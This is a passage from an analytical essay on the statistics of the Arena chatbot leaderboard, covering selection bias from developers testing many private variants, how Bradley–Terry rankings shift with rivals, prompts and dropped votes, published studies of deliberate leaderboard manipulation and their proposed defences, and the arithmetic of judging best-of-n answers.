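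If a developer tests 50 identical versions, t is zero. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would score about 14 points above its true score (2.25 × 6.3), all of it noise gain. A 95% confidence interval at 3,000 votes extends about 12 points either way. In about 72% of such tests, the winner's whole interval would lie above its true score.

The result changes when the versions differ in quality. The table uses 27 versions, the number Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta, with 3,000 votes each. The values of t are illustrative.

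| Spread of true scores (t) | Excess over the average version | Real gain | Noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 15 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

As the versions become more different, the winning score rises, but noise contributes less to it. Noise raises the winning score most when the versions are identical.

With fewer votes, luck accounts for more of the gain. If t is 15 and each of the 27 versions gets 1,000 votes instead of 3,000, the noise gain rises from 5 points to 13 and the real gain falls from 28 to 24. Arena's defence assumes at least 3,000 votes, but its April 2026 policy sets a minimum of 1,000.

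The calculation also assumes that the developer chooses only by Arena score. A developer that also considers cost or its own tests will sometimes pass over the top-scoring version, so its average gain on Arena will be smaller.

### Two simulations of different things

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average true score of 1200. They generated battles, estimated the scores with the Bradley–Terry model and recorded the highest estimate as they increased the number of versions to 50.

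The paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues gives two inconsistent estimates of the gain from picking the best version. A summary of the findings gives about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20. Their NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for this gain, and their conference slides feature the simulation of two competing developers instead.

By the formula, a developer needs versions whose true scores have a spread of about 26 points to gain 50 points from 20 versions, and a spread of about 65 to gain 100 points from ten. With a spread of 65, two versions would typically differ by 73 points, more than the 56 points between first and 20th place on Arena. Singh and colleagues themselves describe a developer's final candidates as close in overall quality, so the 100-point figure isn't credible.

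Arena criticized the simulation in its public reply and in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objecting that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. The table above supports the objection, since raising t from 10 to 40 more than triples the excess. Singh and colleagues use a spread of 20 as an example in their appendix but don't derive it from data.

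Arena also said that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and never used the Bradley–Terry model. The May 2025 paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so Arena may have been responding to an earlier draft. The difference is minor either way, because after thousands of votes the Bradley–Terry estimates follow very nearly a bell curve.

The more important objection is that the simulation didn't separate differences between models from luck in the votes. The paper's appendix calls the entire excess "selection bias" and concludes that the bias remains even with unlimited votes. But with unlimited votes every score would be exact, so all of the remaining excess would be real gain from the developer picking its best version.

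The appendix also overstates the excess because it replaces m(N), the average maximum, with an upper bound, √(2 ln N). For 50 versions, the bound is 2.80 and the average is 2.25, so the paper reports an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical versions when the correct figure is 14. For 50 versions with a true spread of 20 points, the paper reports a bias of about 56 points. The exact calculation gives an excess of 47 points, of which 43 are real gain and 4 are luck.

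Arena ran its own simulation, using real battle data to set the starting scores and then entering identical models. It reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points from the formula, and ties could explain the difference, since a tie moves a score less than a win or loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the expected gain would fall from 14 points to about 12.

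The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises a score. The critics' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions, and Arena's simulation gives 11. The much larger numbers in the dispute come from assuming that the versions differ in quality.

Arena's technical note also cites a scaling law in which the bias grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, shrinks as the number of battles increases, and depends on a constant C. Arena calls the resulting bias tiny, but the formula can't show how large it is without a value for C, which Arena doesn't give. If the noise follows a bell curve, the ceiling on the bias for M versions with n battles each is 347.4 × √(2 ln M / n). With 50 versions and 3,000 battles each, this gives the critics' figure of 17.7 points.

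Arena describes its 11-point boost as minimal. That is fair for someone choosing a chatbot, because a model with an 11-point advantage wins only about 51.6% of votes against its opponent. The boost matters more to a developer competing for rank. If the 20 leading models were evenly spaced across 56 points, 11 extra points would move a model past three or four of them.

### What happened on the real site

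Singh and colleagues also tested selection on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena that they were the same. They used only two to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models had scores in between.

Each score had a confidence interval of roughly 21 points either way, which implies that s was about 11. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 12 points on average, and by at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. The result is therefore ordinary luck, as Arena said when it pointed out that the intervals overlap. (Arena gave the lower score as 1054.)

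The 17-point gap is also larger than what a developer would gain, because it compares the lucky copy with the unlucky one. Publishing the higher score would give the developer 8.5 points more than the average of the two. Over many such pairs, the gain would average about 6 points.

Arena argued that there was no evidence the two copies would rank differently. That is a reasonable reading of its published rank spreads, which take the intervals into account. But anyone who sorts the models by score alone would put four competitors between the two copies.

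Singh and colleagues call the gain from identical copies a "very conservative lower bound" on the benefit of multiple submissions. This is true of the total gain, since versions that differ would also let the developer choose between real differences in quality. But identical copies give an upper bound on the gain from noise, because luck contributes most when the versions are identical.

Their other test used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both were strong final candidates by Cohere's internal measurements, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. But the paper describes these as "the extreme ends" of the scores the two models obtained, so the authors may have picked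 an unusually large gap.

Taken at face value, the 38-point gap suggests a true spread of about 24 points between versions, though one pair is very weak evidence. The sample ranking that LMArena published with its code includes three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scores of 1124, 1098 and 1075. Their true spread is also about 24 points after subtracting the voting noise. But Google released these versions one after another, and versions tested side by side may be more alike.

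If 24 points were typical, the best of 27 versions would score about 50 points above the average one, and only 3 of those points would come from luck. Arena would then be right that luck adds little to the published score. The critics' complaint about unequal access would still be valid, since 27 tries would give a large advantage.

Private testing on Arena would account for only part of that advantage. The 50 points are relative to the average version, which assumes the developer would otherwise choose at random. In practice, it would choose using its own tests and get some of the improvement without Arena.

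Nobody outside Arena and the developers knows the real spread in scores among a developer's variants. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants but couldn't see their scores. Seven of them were named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, which might mean they were small changes to one design, but the names don't show how much their scores differed. Arena has the scores and could settle this part of the dispute by publishing the spread without naming any developer.

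### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena says that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because new people keep voting. How quickly depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If Arena combines fresh votes with those from the private test, the share of the noise gain that remains is roughly

old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the noise gain remains. The top-scoring of 50 identical versions would still score about 9 points too high, down from 14. In the example with 27 versions and a true spread of 15 points, the noise gain would fall from 5 points to 3, and the real gain would stay the same.

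Arena would need 27,000 fresh votes to reduce the noise gain to a tenth of its original size. It collected about 3 million votes in its first two years, or roughly 4,000 a day. At that pace, a model that appeared in a tenth of all battles would get 2,000 fresh votes in five days and 27,000 in just over two months. Arena's statement is therefore true in the long run, but a pooled score could still contain much of the noise gain during the week a developer announces its model.

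Discarding the old votes removes the noise gain immediately but makes the score less precise. In the example with 27 versions, a pooled score from 5,000 votes would typically miss the true score by about 6 points, while a score from the 2,000 fresh votes alone would miss by about 8. Pooling can therefore be more accurate overall, but its errors tend to favour the developers that tested the most versions. Errors in a fresh score don't favour any particular developer, which is a good reason to accept the lower precision in a ranking that is supposed to treat competitors equally.

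Arena's current rules don't specify which method it uses, but its older documents suggest pooling. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, a model released during its private test switched immediately to the process for public models, and the policy didn't provide for restarting the vote count. Arena's reply to its critics promised an "additional 2,000 fresh votes", which also sounds like adding to an existing total. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't specify a number of votes.

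Arena sometimes throws votes away. In July 2026, it dropped votes from Claude Fable 5's scores, including some cast after the model was publicly listed in June. This shows that Arena can restart a count, but not that it does so whenever a developer has tested a model privately.

Outsiders can't answer the question from the public ranking code either, because it calculates scores from whichever votes Arena has already chosen to include. They could check with a complete list of dated votes. LMArena promised to share all votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, with model identities, but in its 2026 policy Arena promises only to release portions of its data periodically.

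### Correcting the winner's score

Arena could also correct a winning score without waiting for new votes, because it knows how all the other versions scored. Statisticians call this kind of correction inference on winners. It takes into account that the score would not have been published if another version had scored higher.

Suppose a developer tests the two copies of Aya Vision 8B and publishes the 1069 because it beat the other copy's 1052. If the winning copy had scored below 1052, the developer would have published the other one. A statistician therefore excludes scores below 1052 from the winning copy's possible results. The corrected estimate is the true score that would make 1069 the median of the remaining possible results.

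In this case the correction is less than a point, because the winner's lead was large relative to the voting noise. If the other copy had scored 1067, the same method would have reduced the winner's 1069 to about 1031, far below the loser's score. A narrow win suggests that luck may have decided the result, but a 38-point reduction seems too large to be a best guess. Statisticians have developed hybrid methods that limit such extreme corrections.

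A related method, shrinkage, moves the winner's score towards the average of all the versions. Suppose 27 versions average 1200, their measured scores have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, and voting noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. Voting noise then accounts for about 15% of the variance in scores (6.3² / 16.3²). If the winner scored 1233, shrinkage would cut its 33-point lead over the average by 15%, correcting its score to 1228.

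Shrinkage suits this problem well because it uses the whole set of scores to estimate how much the versions really differ. If all 27 versions were identical, their measured scores would vary about as much as expected from voting noise alone, and the method would move the winner's score almost all the way back to the average. It works less well with two or three versions, which are too few to estimate reliably how much they differ.

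Readers who see only the winning score can't make either correction, because they don't know how the discarded versions scored or even how many there were. Arena has this information and could publish a corrected score for the released model while keeping the other results private.

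## Do rankings depend on which rivals, prompts and votes enter?

A model's Arena score depends partly on votes that don't involve it. Arena fits all the scores together, so a new rival, a different mix of prompts or votes between two other models can change a model's score even when its answers haven't changed. How much this matters depends on whether one score per model is enough to describe what voters prefer.

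### When rivals matter

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. Both results are odds of 1.5 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69% of votes. If A really does beat C 69% of the time, the three results are consistent, and with enough votes the program will reach the same scores whichever pairs the site shows most. Showing A against B ten times as often as the other pairs would make C's score noisier than necessary, but it wouldn't favour any model.

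Now suppose that C beats A 60% of the time, so that the three models form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. This can happen even if no individual voter has circular preferences. For example, 20% of voters might rank the models A, B, C, another 20% B, C, A, and another 20% C, A, B, while the remaining 40% vote at random. A then gets 60% of the vote against B, with 40% from the two groups that prefer it and 20% from the random voters. The other two pairs work the same way. Prompts can also produce a loop if the models are good at different tasks.

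No set of three scores can reproduce a loop, so the program has to compromise. If all three pairs come up equally often, it gives the models the same score. If A meets B ten times as often as either of them meets C, the A–B result dominates. Out of every 12 votes, A wins 6.4 on average, B wins 4.6 and C wins 1. The best-fitting scores are those for which each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. By symmetry, C ends up halfway between the others. If A is x above C in log-odds and B is x below, then

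10 / (1 + e^(−2x)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 6.4

which gives x ≈ 0.173. A therefore leads B by about 0.346 in log-odds, or 60 points, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place on Arena mentioned earlier. The site created this lead by choosing which pairs to show.

Arena's correction for how often it shows each pair removes this lead. Each A–B vote then counts a tenth as much as a vote on any other pair, and the three models tie again.

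But suppose someone enters an exact copy of C. B now beats two of its opponents 60% of the time and loses to the third, while A beats one and loses to two. B's average win rate rises to 53.3% and A's falls to 46.7%. Even if all six pairs count equally, B now leads A by about 35 points. With ten copies of C, the lead is about 108 points. Voters' preferences haven't changed, and A still beats B 60% of the time. Reweighting can't undo this, because it only makes the existing pairs count equally, and each copy of C adds new pairs.

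### The Borda count

The explanation comes from voting theory. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies how AI systems learn from human preferences, but one of its theorems applies to any ranking fitted this way. If all pairs are equally common and votes are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates by their Borda count, which is a candidate's average chance of beating the others. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all n candidates, and the first choice gets n points, the second n − 1, and so on.

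The theorem follows from the same matching of predicted and actual wins. Let s_i be model i's score and p_ij the share of votes that it wins against model j. At the best fit,

Σ_j 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)) = Σ_j p_ij

If we count each model as drawing with itself, both sides increase by a half and every model faces the same list of opponents. The left side then rises whenever s_i rises. So a model with a higher average win rate than another must also have a higher score.

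An average over opponents depends on which opponents are included. Such a rule violates what voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding C can change the order of A and B. Under the Borda rule, voters can also sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. For example, a supporter of A can rank A's strongest competitor last, however good it is.

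This matters on Arena because real votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A small test by Chiang and colleagues shows how much the gap between two models can depend on the topic. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those results correspond to gaps of nearly 590 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic is very few, and the judge came from the same family as one of the contestants, but neither easily explains a difference that large. The gap between two models in a ranking is an average over whatever people happened to ask.

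### What reweighting can correct

Arena claims in its April policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased."

A score can only be unbiased relative to some target. Chiang and colleagues chose as their target the scores that would fit best if every pair of models appeared equally often. This target exists even if preferences contain loops, and their method for confidence intervals still works when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Arena's claim is therefore correct for a fixed list of models and a fixed mix of prompts, provided that the site gives every pair some chance of appearing.

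That condition fails for models that were never on the site together. A model that Arena retired in 2024 has no votes against one released in 2026, so weighting the votes can't supply the missing comparison. The program instead estimates how the two compare from their results against other models, and this estimate depends on the assumption that one score per model is enough.

Rankings can also depend on how long two models are on the site together. Chen and colleagues note that Arena changes its sampling weights when it adds and retires models. If Arena weights each vote using the pair's chance of being sampled at the time, pairs still don't count equally, because a pair that was available for one month gets about a twelfth of the total weight of a pair that was available for a year.

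Reweighting also makes the scores noisier. In the example with the loop, each vote between B and C counts ten times as much as a vote between A and B, so a few odd votes on a rarely shown pair can change the scores a lot.

Even when the method works as intended, it corrects only for how often the site showed each pair. Arena's claim is about these sampling probabilities and is largely right. But the copy of C shows that the order of two models depends on which other models are in the ranking, and a reader could easily take "unbiased" to mean that it doesn't.

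### Arena's plan for choosing pairs

The founders' early proposal to favour the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most is a form of what statisticians call active sampling. Under Chiang and colleagues' rule, the chance of showing a pair would be proportional to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is the estimated variance of its result. The expression measures how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, but one has 100 votes and the other has 400, the site would show the first about eight times as often.

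Active sampling reduces the number of votes needed to estimate win rates between pairs of models more than the number needed to estimate the models' scores. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating pairwise win rates to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with active sampling. Estimating the models' scores took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with active sampling, a reduction of only about 5%. The simulation generated its votes from a Bradley–Terry model, so it couldn't show how active sampling performs when preferences form loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

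Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using this rule and urged it to start. The April policy doesn't mention it. Adopting it would make better use of voters' time, but it wouldn't make the ranking independent of which models enter.

### When a model leaves

Removing a model can distort a ranking, just as adding one can, especially if the prompts are changing, because the removed model's score is based on the older mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024.

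To see what effect this could have, they simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The models had different strengths. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. In one version, all four models took part throughout, while in the other, D left after the first 1,000 battles.

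After D left, A and D ranked lower than they did when no model left, and B and C ranked higher. B's early wins over D still counted, but the two were never compared on the task where D was stronger. Reweighting the pairs wouldn't correct this, because D has no votes from the second half.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models as the true one. That ranking blends old and new prompts, and someone choosing a model today might prefer one based only on recent prompts. They also picked the win rates by hand, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. The simulation shows that withdrawals can reorder a ranking, but not how often they do.

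The second simulation concerned a different risk, that if many models leave, some of those that remain may have few opponents in common. In the worst case, the models split into two groups that have never met. The program could then add 100 points to every model in one group without changing its predictions for any battle that took place, so the votes could not determine how the groups compare. The votes also cannot determine the gap between the groups if one group wins every battle against the other, because a larger gap would always fit the votes better.

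One simulation had 2,000 battles between seven models with true scores between 1000 and 1450. The program ranked the models correctly when every model could meet every other, but it put the lowest four in the wrong order when the models could meet only some of the others.

As long as the models remain connected, this problem is noise, because the simulated votes followed one score per model. As a rough calculation, suppose seven evenly matched models formed a single chain, each meeting only its neighbours. Then 2,000 votes would provide about 333 per link. Chance would give the estimated gap at each link a spread of about 19 points, and the estimated gap between the two ends of the chain a spread of about 47. More votes would fix this noise, but not the distortion caused by D's departure.

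Arena's public ranking has probably not split into groups of models with no matches linking them, and Singh and colleagues claim only that it could. New models are matched against a range of established ones, which links them indirectly to every model those have been matched against. Comparisons between models released years apart deserve more caution, because they rely on a long chain of intermediate results and on prompts that have changed over time.

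### Steering a ranking on purpose

If rivals, prompts and unrelated votes can shift a ranking by accident, someone could also use them to shift it deliberately. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the change that would raise it most in the ranking.

| What they changed | Largest rise |
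|---|---|
| Up to ten copies of a chosen rival | 15 places |
| Up to 10,000 added votes on favourable prompts | 15 places |
| Up to 10,000 insincere votes | 20 places |
| Copies of rivals and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

Strategic nomination means entering a rival to help another model. The rival helps if the favoured model beats it more reliably than the favoured model's competitors do, like C in the example above. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way. Most gains were much smaller, and the models' best gains averaged 2.74 places.

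These results look more alarming than they should because each copy came with all of the original's votes. An average model in the dataset had about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add around 36,000 votes to a set of 100,000. Ten copies of the busiest model, which had 14,000 battles, would add 140,000. A developer who enters a model on Arena brings no votes with it, and Arena decides how often to show it. Fleisig and colleagues also counted every vote equally, as the standard Bradley–Terry method does. Arena's reweighting would stop a copied rival from counting for more just because it had played more often, though the rival would still count as an extra opponent.

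A manipulator may also have to release the copies publicly. A nominated rival affects other models' scores only if Arena includes its votes in the calculation. Arena lists only publicly available models, and its policy doesn't specify whether votes on unlisted private variants affect other models' scores.

More convincing evidence that rivals matter comes from a test in which Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's family of models at a time, without adding any, and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Depending on the family removed, a model could move one to four places up or down. Removing votes at random also changes the order, and this explained some of the movement. But random removal had a smaller effect than the lift that some models got from the presence of the ChatGPT, Llama or Command R families. So even in ordinary use, a model's position depends by a few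 places on which other models are in the ranking, although some of this may come from uneven pairing that Arena's weights would correct.

In strategic prompting, a model's supporters ask the kinds of questions it handles well and vote honestly for whichever answer they prefer. Fleisig and colleagues sorted the votes by language, found the language in which each model ranked highest, and added copies of the votes in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Phi-3 Medium rose from 46th to 32nd with Scots.

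Some of that gain is probably luck. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and there were about 40 languages to choose from. A model's best result among many small samples will often be a fluke, and copying those votes thousands of times makes the fluke count as a real strength. The same selection effect raises the best score among several identical versions. The researchers also found that models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation. But luck can't explain all of the gain, because the largest gain was still 14 places when they sorted the prompts by four broad traits instead, such as creativity and mathematics.

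An influx of honest Hungarian speakers would have the same effect as a campaign. So would collecting votes from a new group of users, as Arena did when it began counting ordinary chat sessions in May 2026. Any ranking depends on some mix of prompts, and there is no neutral mix to compare it with.

Insincere voting had the largest effect of any single method. Votes between two other models can help a favoured model by lowering its competitors' scores. In the simulation, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places. These results assume that voters know which models they are judging, but Arena tries to prevent this by hiding the names.

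The 45-place figure is an extreme case. Only nine models rose by more than ten places when Fleisig and colleagues combined copied rivals with favourable prompts.

A model can also rise many places through a small change in score, since the models that were easiest to move had many competitors scoring just above them.

### How much effort it would take

All of these experiments used votes that Arena had already released. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to change models' rankings on the live site.

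They also tested whether a larger ranking would be harder to manipulate. On datasets between a quarter and twice the original size, changing about 10% of the votes produced roughly the same rise, so the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. If the pattern holds at that size, 10,000 votes in the experiment correspond to 500,000 on the real site. Small gains of two or three places, which took up to 2,000 votes in the experiment, would take up to 100,000.

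This is a long extrapolation, and the researchers made their larger datasets by resampling the original votes rather than collecting new ones. Still, it suggests that moving a model far up the main ranking would take a very large campaign. Arena's newer rankings for particular uses, such as coding and search, have vote counts closer to the experiment's and are more exposed to such campaigns.

### Defences and their costs

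One defence is to change how the ranking counts wins. Among Pacific island states, Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting and nomination worked in Kiribati but seemed far less effective in Nauru. With Nauru's harmonic weights, the order of candidates near the bottom of a ballot hardly matters, so adding weak candidates gains little.

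Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea. They first put the models in order of their win rates, then gave each model's wins the weight

w = (1 − β) + β / r

where r is the model's place in that order and β controls the strength of the change. With β at 0, every win counts equally. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth-placed model counts as about 0.33.

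| β | Largest rise from nomination | Average best rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places |

The researchers prefer a setting of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest rise but slightly increases the average rise. A setting of 0.5 reduces both and keeps the ranking closer to the original. Either choice needs testing on other votes, because the researchers compared the settings on the same 55 models.

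Harmonic weighting has a more basic problem. Suppose the first- and tenth-placed models each win half of the votes when they meet. With β at 0.75, the leader's wins count for about three times as much, so an even contest counts as a clear victory. The gap between two scores then no longer gives the chance that one model beats the other, which is the main thing Arena scores are meant to show. Fleisig and colleagues leave such trade-offs to future work. As a simpler precaution, they suggest stopping anyone from entering many similar models at once.

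They suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of extra questions in Hungarian would count no more than a few. Small groups then become a new weak point, because if Scots counted as much as English, a handful of votes on Scots prompts could move the whole ranking. Someone would also have to decide what the groups are. Fleisig and colleagues outline a smoother version, in which each additional prompt that resembles earlier ones has less effect, but they haven't tested it.

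To limit insincere voting, Arena could require people to log in and verify their identity, look for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. These checks wouldn't catch a coordinated group in which each member casts only a few dishonest votes.

An early test by Chiang and colleagues shows how difficult detection can be. They compared each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs and flagged users whose pattern was unusual. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of 25 users who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Someone trying to manipulate the ranking would presumably behave more carefully than users who send such prompts. Requiring verification would also put off some honest visitors, which would change who votes.

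### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide a ranking even when no one is trying to influence it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to find the most influential votes. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the votes that affect it most and recalculates the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

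In both removed votes, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these affect a score unusually strongly because the program gives the stronger model a high chance of winning. Even so, for a model with 5,000 votes, removing two such losses would raise its score by only roughly a third of a point, while luck in the votes gives the score a spread of about 5 points. The two previews were therefore practically tied, and a fresh set of votes could easily have put either first.

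Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings, including one of professional basketball teams:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
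| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

A ranking can be fragile without having been manipulated, as the basketball result illustrates. Removing 17 games would change the leading team, but that doesn't show those games were fixed. Any close contest depends on a small number of results, and the program searches for the ones whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two Arena votes at random would almost never have changed the leader.

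In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, offered more ordinary explanations for the decisive votes: "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention." The two voters may also have meant their votes, since a stronger model sometimes gives a worse answer. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the two votes, it could judge only that most users would have chosen differently.

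MT-bench's ranking was the most robust, which Huang and colleagues tentatively credit to its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a clear leader more likely. The researchers found that rankings are fragile when scores are close, so the small number of models could explain much of the difference in robustness.

Arena publishes confidence intervals, which should keep readers from taking a near-tie too seriously, but they don't solve the problem completely. In some of the rankings that Huang and colleagues checked, one model was the only leader, even allowing for its interval, until they removed a small share of the votes.

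The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so Arena could run it before announcing a new leader and publish how many votes first place depends on. It could also inspect those votes individually, although a careless click and a dishonest vote can look the same in the records.

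## Should people judge a system's best answers or its typical ones?

When a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the best one, users get that version. But when the developer shows evaluators the best of several answers, the next person who asks the same question gets a new answer, which may be much worse.

### Two views of a picked answer

One view is that evaluators should judge a system's ordinary answers, because those are what users get. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on whether Czech speakers can recognize AI poetry, used ordinary output. The researchers told a model that it was a proficient Czech poet and had it continue existing poems that they had cut off partway through. They wanted the kind of low-effort text they expect to flood the internet, and they acknowledged that it didn't show AI's full creative potential. The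 sample may be slightly worse than what readers will see online, since people who post AI poems probably discard some first.

One argument for picking a system's best answers is that a program which writes many drafts, checks them and returns the best is still a system, and its users get the checked answer. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) takes this approach to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, verifying and refining proofs before anyone grades them.

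The second argument is that one success shows what a system can do. If a model finds a correct proof of an open conjecture on its thousandth attempt, the 999 failures don't make the proof any less correct. But *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, with blanks for the expense, the amount of human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the results. A proof picked from many attempts shows that such a claim is true for some set of values, but readers still need to know what those values are.

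Whether to judge a system's best answer or its typical one depends on who selects the answer, what they know when they select it, and whether users' answers are selected the same way. Suppose a coding assistant writes 32 programs, runs the customer's own tests on each and returns one that passes. Evaluators should then judge the program it returns, because no customer receives a random draft. If an engineer instead reads the 32 programs and puts the best one in an advertisement, customers will get worse programs than the one they saw. A customer could make up the difference by generating 32 programs herself, at 32 times the cost, but only if she has tests or another way to tell good programs from bad ones.

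### The arithmetic of best-of-n answers

Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and a perfect picker keeps the best. The model then writes one more answer, and a judge compares the two. All n + 1 answers came from the same process, so each is equally likely to be the best of them all. The new one is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the picked answer therefore wins with probability

n / (n + 1)

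The best of n answers from a model would beat a single new answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two answers and 97% for 32. These odds of n to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(n) points on Arena's scale, or 120 points for two answers and 602 for 32.

Real pickers make mistakes, so suppose that answer quality and the picker's ratings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The picker's choice from 32 answers then beats a fresh answer about 78% of the time, compared with 97% for a perfect picker, and its choice from two wins 58% of the time. A 58% win rate is still equivalent to a lead of about 56 points, as large as the gap that Hays and colleagues reported between first and 20th place on Arena. The gain on the real site would be smaller, because this calculation assumes that voters always prefer the better answer. Even so, a company that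 secretly sent voters the better of two drafts could gain a great deal.

For tasks with a right answer, the question is how often at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is 81%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore look fairly reliable when people judge only its best answer.

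The 81% holds only if someone can find the correct answer among the wrong ones. On average, 1.6 of the 32 answers are correct and 30.4 are wrong. A picker who accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would accept 1.4 correct and 3.0 wrong. If the picker then chooses at random among the accepted answers, the result is correct only about a third of the time. The table shows the chance of getting a correct answer with different pickers, who guess if no answer looks acceptable.

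| Picker | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones | 30% | 69% | 83% |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | 23% | 32% | 32% |
| Picks at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With the less careful picker, generating more than 32 answers barely raises the system's success rate, because wrong answers that look right increase in number as fast as correct ones. The success rate then depends mostly on the picker.

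The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If a model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds falls from 81% to 48%. Converting between a single-attempt average and a best-of-32 result therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread across problems.

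### Poems and research ideas

Köbis and Mossink directly tested the effect of selection, using poems by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In one condition a person chose which of the model's poems the judges saw, and in the other the researchers drew the poems at random. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the judges had a financial incentive to tell human poems from artificial ones, and in the first study they were right about half the time, no better than chance. They recognized the artificial poems more often when the poems were randomly chosen.

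The claim that readers couldn't tell GPT-2's poems from human ones was therefore partly about GPT-2 and partly about the person who chose the poems. Judges still preferred the human poems 57% of the time in the first study, so picking hid the poems' origin better than it improved them. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a study of AI poetry in classical Chinese, likewise attributes the judges' difficulty to poems that involved manual intervention. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and its discarded poems were probably much worse than its best ones. A newer model whose poems are all competent would gain less from the same picking.

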